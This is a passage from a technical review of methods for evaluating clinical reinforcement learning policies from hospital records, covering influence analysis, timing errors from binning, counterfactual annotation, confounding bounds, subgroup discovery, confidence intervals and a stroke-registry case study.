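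The evaluation policy recommended the action clinicians had taken most often in the 50 most similar patient states. Although this policy was close to current practice, the analysis flagged six transitions, and the paper describes an intensive care doctor's assessment of two of them.

In one flagged transition, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped and nobody treated it. The surrounding records showed a conscious, alert patient with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure. The intensivist concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. The researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal reading, 80 mmHg, and repeated the analysis, which no longer flagged the transition.

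In the other case, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure both worsened sharply, but the record showed no treatment until the next step. The intensivist attributed the delay to an error in the recorded time. The researchers moved two fluid treatments back by one step, and the flag again disappeared.

Reviewing six of nearly 7,000 transitions uncovered real problems that a summary statistic would have hidden. It is harder to tell whether the corrections made the estimate more accurate, because nobody knows the policy's true value, and the paper reports that the flags went away but not how far the estimate moved. The first correction is also debatable. If the dip was real and harmless, replacing it with a normal reading removed an example of a patient who recovered without treatment.

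The only reviewer was an intensivist on the research team who had helped choose the patients and decide which measurements should count most when comparing them. The study can't show whether independent clinicians would reach the same verdicts. Tang and Wiens warn that expert review of a policy's recommendations is hard to standardise and prone to confirmation bias. Reviewing records carries a similar risk if the reviewer knows whether a correction would help the policy.

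### Stable estimates that are wrong

An estimate can be stable, in that no single record affects it much, and still be far from the true value. In the made-up case from the first section, doctors gave a low dose to patients they could see were less ill. The estimate of 80 rested on 100 low-dose patients, of whom 10 died. Removing one who died would raise it to 81.8, a change of 2.3%, and removing a survivor would change it by 0.25%. Influence analysis would flag none of these patients, yet the true value is 30. Reviewing them one at a time would probably not help either, since a low dose followed by survival is believable for any of them.

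Errors that many records share are just as hard to find. In a group ten times the size of the earlier one, 30 neighbours have a reward of −0.5, and the same recording fault gives the other ten −0.9. The average is again −0.6, and the faulty records again shift it by 0.1. But removing any one of them changes the estimate by only 1.3%, because the other nine remain. A larger dataset makes such errors harder to find, because each record has less influence while the shared error stays the same size.

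Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues say that their method complements error bounds and is not exhaustive. They argue that researchers should use clinicians' knowledge during evaluation because the data alone may never be enough, and because hospitals will need clinicians to adopt any such tool anyway. This is a reasonable defence of reviewing flagged records, but it gives much less support to the verdict that an evaluation with no flags "appears reliable".

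### Timing errors across a whole dataset

The intensivist found one treatment recorded at the wrong time, but researchers can introduce the same kind of error into most of a dataset when they prepare it. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, and researchers usually sort these events into equal intervals, a step known as binning. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that applied reinforcement learning to health records and found that 43 used binned data. Four-hour intervals, as in the 2018 sepsis study, are standard in sepsis research.

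Frost's team examined 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who were receiving continuous insulin. They looked for cases where staff raised the insulin rate because of a high glucose reading, or cut or stopped it because of a low one. Staff typically responded 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Binned datasets often pair the treatment in one interval with the average measurements from the interval before, so that the state cannot include effects of the treatment. But when a reading and the response to it fall in the same interval, the reading becomes part of the next state, and the data seem to show that extra insulin caused high glucose. More than 70% of the pairs of readings and responses fell in the same interval, and the share rose with wider intervals.

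To measure the effect on evaluation, the team used a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients and decisions at irregular times. They trained policies on the original data and on resampled versions, estimated each policy's value with FQE, and then ran it in the simulator. With the original data, FQE was reasonably accurate. With data binned into two-hour or four-hour intervals, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. All the policies trained on four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from.

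Influence analysis would probably not catch this problem, though Frost and colleagues did not test the method. The distortion affected the whole simulated dataset, which had ten million transitions before binning, so no single record would stand out. The 2020 hypotension study was less exposed because it placed its steps when treatment changed, rather than on a fixed schedule, and filled gaps of over four hours.

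The effect may be larger or smaller in sepsis. The simulator tracked far fewer measurements than an intensive care unit does, and it set the time between decisions at random, whereas doctors return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Still, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) also gives reason to doubt the four-hour convention. In its comparison, policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps had the best overall performance and stability, although the pattern varied with the learning setup.

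### Choosing what experts should annotate

In influence analysis, experts judge whether a recorded event is believable. Experts can also supply information that the records lack. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) proposed asking clinicians what would probably have happened to a patient under a different treatment. These answers, called counterfactual annotations, could fill gaps where clinicians rarely gave the treatment that a policy recommends.

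Adding clinicians' answers to the data as extra patients biases the estimate, even if every answer is right. In an example from Tang and Wiens, half of all patients have a reward of 1 and half have 0, whatever the treatment, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The dataset has one patient of each kind. If a clinician annotates only the patient with a reward of 1, that kind of patient appears twice and the estimate for a new policy becomes 2/3. Tang and Wiens correct this by splitting each patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotations, so that every patient still counts once.

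Their method makes the strong assumption that annotations are right on average. For a long stay, the clinician has to predict how the rest of the stay would go if staff gave the other treatment now and followed the proposed policy from then on. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied problems with a single decision and found that flawed annotations can make an estimate worse than using none. The safest approach was to use annotations only in the forecasting part of a doubly robust estimator and to correct the forecast with real outcomes. If annotations raise the forecast for a treatment to 90 but patients who received it averaged 60, the correction subtracts 30 on average.

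That protection requires known treatment probabilities, which hospitals do not have, and at least some patients who received the treatment. Annotations can make an estimate less variable when few patients received the treatment. If clinicians never gave it, there are no real outcomes to correct the annotators' errors, so the estimate depends entirely on the annotators being right.

Expert time is also expensive. Mandyam (2025), in *APRIL*, used language models as annotators instead and found that their predictions improved estimates in most cases, up to a point. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out which annotations are worth buying when sources differ in cost and accuracy. Their analysis also covers single decisions and uses annotations only in the forecast. Considering one treatment in one state,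 and an annotator no noisier than the real outcomes, every further annotation helps as long as

$$\varepsilon^2 \le \frac{(1-\pi_b)\,\sigma_g^2}{2n}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the annotator's average error, $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the annotations, $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' probability of giving the treatment and $n$ is the number of real outcomes already available for the forecast. If clinicians give the treatment 20% of the time and the variance is 0.05, the annotator's average error can be as large as 0.07 with four real outcomes, but only 0.014 with 100. Beyond that limit, a few annotations may still help, but many would do harm by outweighing the real data. In a simulated clinical problem, choosing annotations this way cut the mean squared error by about 21% compared with using none.

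In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) ask experts an easier question: what actually happened, according to a written record? They worked with a homelessness charity that had about 40,000 casenotes and wanted to know whether more frequent outreach would help people into housing. A language model can label every note cheaply, but it tended to miss progress. By the experts' coding, 4.6% of notes recorded a major milestone. Before extra training, the model's figure was 3.6 percentage points lower.

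Their method gives each note a probability of expert review, which is higher where a label would most reduce the variance of the policy's estimated value. For housing placement, when experts could label 30% to 50% of the data, it matched the precision of purely random selection with 26% to 31% fewer expert labels. Because the selection probabilities are known, the reviewed notes can also be used to correct the model's errors throughout the dataset. A hospital could similarly have clinicians review a random sample of transitions along with the influential ones. A fault that affected a quarter of the records, like the one in the group of 40 above, would turn up in about five of every 20 sampled, if a clinician could recognise it from the chart.

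## 2020 to 2026: unrecorded factors, patient subgroups and confidence intervals

Influence analysis can identify a suspect record, but it cannot detect a factor that was never recorded. In the earlier example of 200 patients, an unrecorded difference in severity raised the estimate for the low-dose policy to 80, when its true value was 30. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati, Brunskill and a fourth coauthor worked out how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

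### A limit on hidden factors

If a hidden factor could affect doctors' choices without limit, the records would be compatible with many different values for the same policy. The researchers therefore assume a limit, written Γ (gamma). Consider two patients with the same recorded history $h$ who differ in something unrecorded, $u$ for one and $u'$ for the other. For any two treatments $a$ and $a'$,

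$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a \mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h,u')} \le \Gamma.$$

The numerator is the odds that doctors give the first patient $a$ rather than $a'$, and the denominator is the same odds for the second patient. A Γ of 1 means the hidden factor has no effect on treatment. A Γ of 2 means it can at most double the odds, for example by raising the probability of treatment from 41% to 59%.

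This effect compounds over a long stay, even if it sounds small. In a toy case from the paper, half the patients have a hidden factor and a return of 1, and the other half have a return of 0. Treatment makes no difference, so every policy has a value of 0.5. With Γ at 2, doctors at each decision treat patients with the factor 59% of the time and the others 41% of the time.

Patients with the factor are then about 1.41 times as likely to receive treatment at each decision, and 32 times as likely to receive it at all ten decisions. Of every 33 patients whom doctors always treated, 32 have a return of 1. Off-policy evaluation therefore gives "always treat" a value of 32/33, or 0.97, and "never treat" a value of 0.03, however many patients the records contain. With a single decision, the estimate for "always treat" would be 0.59.

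### The worst case for one decision

Because the error grows so fast, a bound that allows for hidden factors at every decision is usually too wide to be useful. Namkoong's group instead assumed that a hidden factor directly affects only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a sepsis patient arrives at the hospital. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often influence this choice. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis and therefore the antibiotics. The researchers assumed that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

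The method looks for the lowest policy value compatible with the records and the chosen Γ. In the example of 200 patients, 10 of the 100 who received the low dose died, so their odds of death were 1 to 9. Nobody knows how the other 100 would have fared on the low dose, but a Γ of 2 means their odds of death could be at most twice as high, or 2 to 9. At that limit, their mortality would be 18%, the policy's overall mortality 14%, and its value about 72 instead of 80. The low dose still looks better than the doctors' decisions, whose value of 50 comes directly from the outcomes and needs no bound.

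The low dose remains preferred until Γ reaches 6, when the worst case falls to 50. The bound does not include the true value of 30 until Γ reaches 13.5. An analyst who was sure that Γ could not exceed 5 would have wrongly recommended the low dose. The records cannot show what Γ is, so the researchers advise asking the doctors who make the decisions.

For longer stays, the method uses ordinary importance weights for the remaining decisions. Namkoong and colleagues tested it in a sepsis simulator with five decisions, comparing two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The preference for early antibiotics held up to a Γ of 5.6 with their bound, but only up to 1.75 with a more naive one. For a treatment that doctors give about half the time, a Γ of 5.6 allows a hidden factor to move the probability of treatment between 30% and 70%, while 1.75 allows only 43%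 to 57%.

A policy that passes this test may still fail if hidden factors affect several decisions. The researchers describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. Assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision seems reasonable for antibiotics on arrival, but much less so for vasopressors, which doctors adjust repeatedly while watching the patient. The method also needs enough overlap at the other decisions, which becomes a problem beyond about ten steps, and the average stay in the 2018 sepsis study had 13 steps.

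### Groups of patients who may benefit or be harmed

A policy can be better than current practice on average and still harm some patients. *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Keramati, Gottesman, Celi, Doshi-Velez and Brunskill, 2022) presents a way to look for such patients. Estimating the effect on each individual would be ideal, but long stays leave too few matching patients for that, so the method forms groups large enough for a fairly confident estimate.

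An algorithm splits the patients by their condition at admission, for example by heart rate, and keeps splitting as long as this lowers a score. Apart from one further term, the score is

$$-\,\text{average of } \hat T^2 \;+\; 2 \times \text{average of } g_{\max}^2\left(\frac{1}{\text{ESS}} - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Here $\hat T$ is the estimated difference in value between the evaluation policy and the clinicians' policy within a patient's group. The bracketed term, multiplied by the square of the largest possible return, $g_{\max}$, is an upper bound on the variance of that estimate. $N$ is the number of patients in the group and ESS is its effective sample size. The score therefore favours groups with large effects and penalises groups with little usable data.

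Suppose the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and a group of 400 patients has an effective sample size of 50. The variance bound is 1/50 − 1/400 = 0.0175. If a split leaves each half with an effective sample size of 25, the bound doubles to 0.035. The split lowers the score only if the estimated effects in the two halves differ by more than 0.37, or about 19 percentage points of mortality. With so little data, the method misses smaller differences even if they are real.

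The remaining term lets clinicians set the smallest effect that matters, such as a 10% change in survival. It penalises groups whose estimated effect, after allowing for uncertainty, falls short of that threshold.

Keramati's group tested the method in a sepsis simulator with 50,000 simulated patients. The policy was better than the simulated clinicians' on average but worse for some patients, including diabetics. The method correctly identified patients with diabetes and a raised heart rate as a group that the policy would harm. With stays of up to 13 steps, it formed four groups on average. A version without the clinicians' threshold formed five, and a version that also lacked the variance bound formed 26, so the variance bound accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Versions with the bound also produced confidence intervals that contained the true group effects more often, but predictions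 for individual patients became poor as stays grew longer.

Keramati and colleagues then used the records of 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They chose a policy close to the clinicians' own so that the effective sample size would not be too small. The method formed five groups. Three appeared to benefit from the policy, while the other two showed no benefit or possible harm.

They also evaluated a policy that was 10 percentage points more likely than the clinicians to give vasopressors. Three groups appeared to do worse under it, all with organ failure scores that indicated high risk. This agreed with an intensivist's expectation that more aggressive use of vasopressors is riskier for sicker patients.

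That agreement is weak evidence, because the link between aggressive treatment and death that misled the 2018 algorithm would produce the same pattern. The researchers also urge caution because their method uses importance sampling twice, once to form the groups and again to estimate the effects. They suggest using the groups to design randomised trials with enough patients to detect benefit or harm in each.

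### Generated patients and honest intervals

When matching patients are scarce, researchers can train a model on the records and use it to generate artificial trajectories under the new policy. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025), with Brunskill as senior author, presents two methods for calculating confidence intervals from a mixture of real and generated data. One covers patients who start in a particular state, and the other, DR-PPI, estimates a policy's average value over all patients.

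DR-PPI splits the real patients into two halves and trains the generative model on one of them. The estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f} \tilde J_i + \frac{1}{n/2}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\left(w_j J_j - \bar J_j\right).$$

The first term is the average return of $N_f$ generated patients treated under the evaluation policy. The second term is a correction that uses the half of the $n$ real patients that the model has not seen. For each one, it multiplies the actual return $J_j$ by the importance weight $w_j$ and subtracts $\bar J_j$, the average return of generated patients who start in the same state. If the generated patients average 0.70, the reweighted real returns average 0.80, and the generated patients matched to them average 0.65, the correction adds 0.15 and the estimate is 0.85. The researchers then swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two results.

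Like a doubly robust estimator, this method uses real outcomes to correct a model's forecast. The interval stays valid even with a poor model, as long as there are enough data and the importance weights are right. But because the correction depends on these weights, a few heavily weighted patients can still make the interval very wide.

The researchers tested DR-PPI on MIMIC-IV patients who received potassium through a drip. The reward was 1 if a patient's potassium was in the normal range within two hours of a dose, and 0 otherwise. They used data from patients on lower doses to estimate the value of the policy followed for patients on higher doses. The actual average return for the higher-dose patients was 0.746.

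| Method | 95% interval | Width | Contains 0.746 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, real patients only | 0.31 to 1.50 | 1.19 | Yes |
| DR-PPI | 0.29 to 1.48 | 1.19 | Yes |
| Importance sampling, generated patients added | 0.711 to 0.719 | 0.008 | No |

DR-PPI was no more precise than importance sampling that used no generated patients. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this to a poor generative model. In a sepsis simulator, where the model was better, DR-PPI's confidence interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.58 for importance sampling.

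Simply adding generated patients to the data gave an estimate quite close to the target, but the confidence interval was far too narrow because the calculation treats each generated trajectory as another patient. Generating more trajectories keeps narrowing the interval, even though the estimate still contains any error from the model.

The researchers suggest calculating both the DR-PPI interval and a bootstrap interval from importance sampling, then using the narrower one. This is risky, since an interval is sometimes narrow because the sample happened to understate the uncertainty, and always choosing the narrower one would favour those cases. They leave a rigorous rule for choosing between them to future work.

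DR-PPI's intervals are also less reliable when the probabilities of clinicians' actions are estimated with error. In a simulated stock-control problem with 11 actions, the intervals contained the true value 96% of the time when the probabilities were exact, but 72% of the time when ten of the 11 were wrong by 0.03. The researchers call that a very large error. However, it corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.15, and even the best model in Raghu and colleagues' sepsis comparison had errors of about that size, so they may be normal in hospital data.

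### Are the higher-dose patients a fair test?

The average of 0.746 was measured in patients on higher doses, but DR-PPI is supposed to estimate how the lower-dose patients would have fared under the same policy. Doctors probably gave higher doses to patients with lower potassium, so the two groups may have had different chances of reaching the normal range. The 2018 test that compared patients with and without vasopressors had the same weakness.

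The groups may also lack overlap, because the researchers separated them at 20 mEq/L. If that cutoff applied to every dose, the lower-dose records would contain no examples of the higher doses. The model that imitates the clinicians would still give those doses probabilities above zero, because it spreads some probability over every option, but no real outcomes would support those estimates.

In 50 repetitions, DR-PPI's interval contained the target 98% of the time. This is weak evidence that the method works, because an interval from 0.29 to 1.48 would also contain many other plausible targets. The simulator results are better evidence, since the researchers could calculate the true values there.

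Even a correct 95% interval of this kind accounts only for chance. In the example of 200 patients, the usual interval for the low-dose policy would be about 68 to 92, far above the true value of 30. An analyst would also need to report a range that accounts for hidden factors, which DR-PPI does not provide.

### A gain that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, published by Kihun Rhee in August 2026, tests an apparently successful policy in several ways. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. Rhee used the records of 44,894 patients in a Korean registry. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

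According to fitted Q-evaluation, the policy was better than the doctors' by 0.0069. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated early, the gain rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. That gain is statistically convincing but clinically very small. One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167, so the gain is only about 0.06 points.

Disability after three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee trained a model to predict that disability from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. With a similar adjustment to the penalty for early deterioration, the gain fell to 0.0025 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.007). For disability after one year, the same kind of adjustment reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

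The one-year comparison better isolates the effect of the severity adjustment. In the three-month analysis, the adjusted reward also omitted an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, so the severity adjustment may not explain the whole change.

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding" and argues that it arises in the reward itself. A patient's condition at admission is the same whichever policy follows, so subtracting a prediction based on it should lower the values of both policies equally. If the difference between them disappears anyway, the original evaluation probably did not adjust fully for severity, which is a simpler explanation than Rhee's. The prediction model used 743 features and the policy's state had only 421, so the state may have left out useful information. Retraining the policy on the new reward could also have changed it. On any of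 these explanations, the original gain is not reliable.

Before making the adjustment, Rhee had tested the gain with an E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value was very high, at 18.37. Calculating it requires a risk ratio, which Rhee obtained by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. This turns a gain of 0.06 disability points into a risk ratio of about 9.4, so a tiny effect can get a huge E-value just because the estimate is precise. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and treats the results as upper bounds. The check also covers only unrecorded factors, so it did not test the effect of stroke severity, which was in the records.

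Across 20 hospitals, the policy also seemed to offer more benefit where doctors agreed with it less, but this correlation shrank from −0.50 to −0.03 after the full adjustment. A difference between mild and severe strokes remained, but Rhee presents it only as an idea for a future trial.

The study leaves open whether reinforcement learning can improve stroke care. Over 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, were already receiving the recommended type of drug, so there was little room for improvement. Nearly all the recorded features were the same at both decisions, which left little for a sequential method to use. Rhee also estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of any real benefit.

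From this experience, Rhee drew up a checklist of six steps. Researchers should:

- confirm the result with fitted Q-evaluation
- check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients
- test for hidden factors
- adjust the reward for the patient's initial prognosis
- compare the result with methods outside reinforcement learning
- check whether subgroup effects are stable

The 10% threshold is demanding. Pei and colleagues' sepsis policy reached only 0.4%. Rhee derived the checklist from a single registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere.

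### From records to clinical use

Zhao's September 2026 review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sets out what a policy would need before and after it reaches patients.

| Stage | What researchers need to establish |
|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, treatments and rewards make clinical sense |
| Identification | The records can support the comparison |
| Estimation | The policy appears better, with the uncertainty stated |
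| Stress testing | The result survives hidden factors, other rewards and a look at subgroups |
| Prospective study | The policy helps when clinicians use it |
| Monitoring | The benefit lasts as patients and practice change |

DR-PPI belongs to the estimation stage, and the work on Γ and subgroups belongs to stress testing. Zhao regards a good retrospective result as an early finding that researchers can use to identify promising treatments and rule out policies with too little support in the data. It is a mistake to describe such a result as an improvement in care.

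Zhao also proposes that researchers publish an "evidence card" with every study, stating the highest stage the study has reached. The card would give results from at least two types of estimator where feasible, the effective sample size, and the share of decisions with little support in the data. It would also list the policies that researchers rejected along the way, to help readers judge whether the published policy came out best of many by chance. The proposal does not include a minimum Γ that a result should withstand, or a maximum interval width, before a policy moves to the next stage.

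Prospective testing could begin with a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations for current patients but clinicians do not see them. This would show whether the policy still makes sense with new patients and live data. When clinicians can accept, change or ignore recommendations, patients would receive a mixture of the algorithm's choices and the clinicians'. The value of this mixture could differ from the estimate for the algorithm alone, and measuring it requires a trial in which clinicians see the recommendations.
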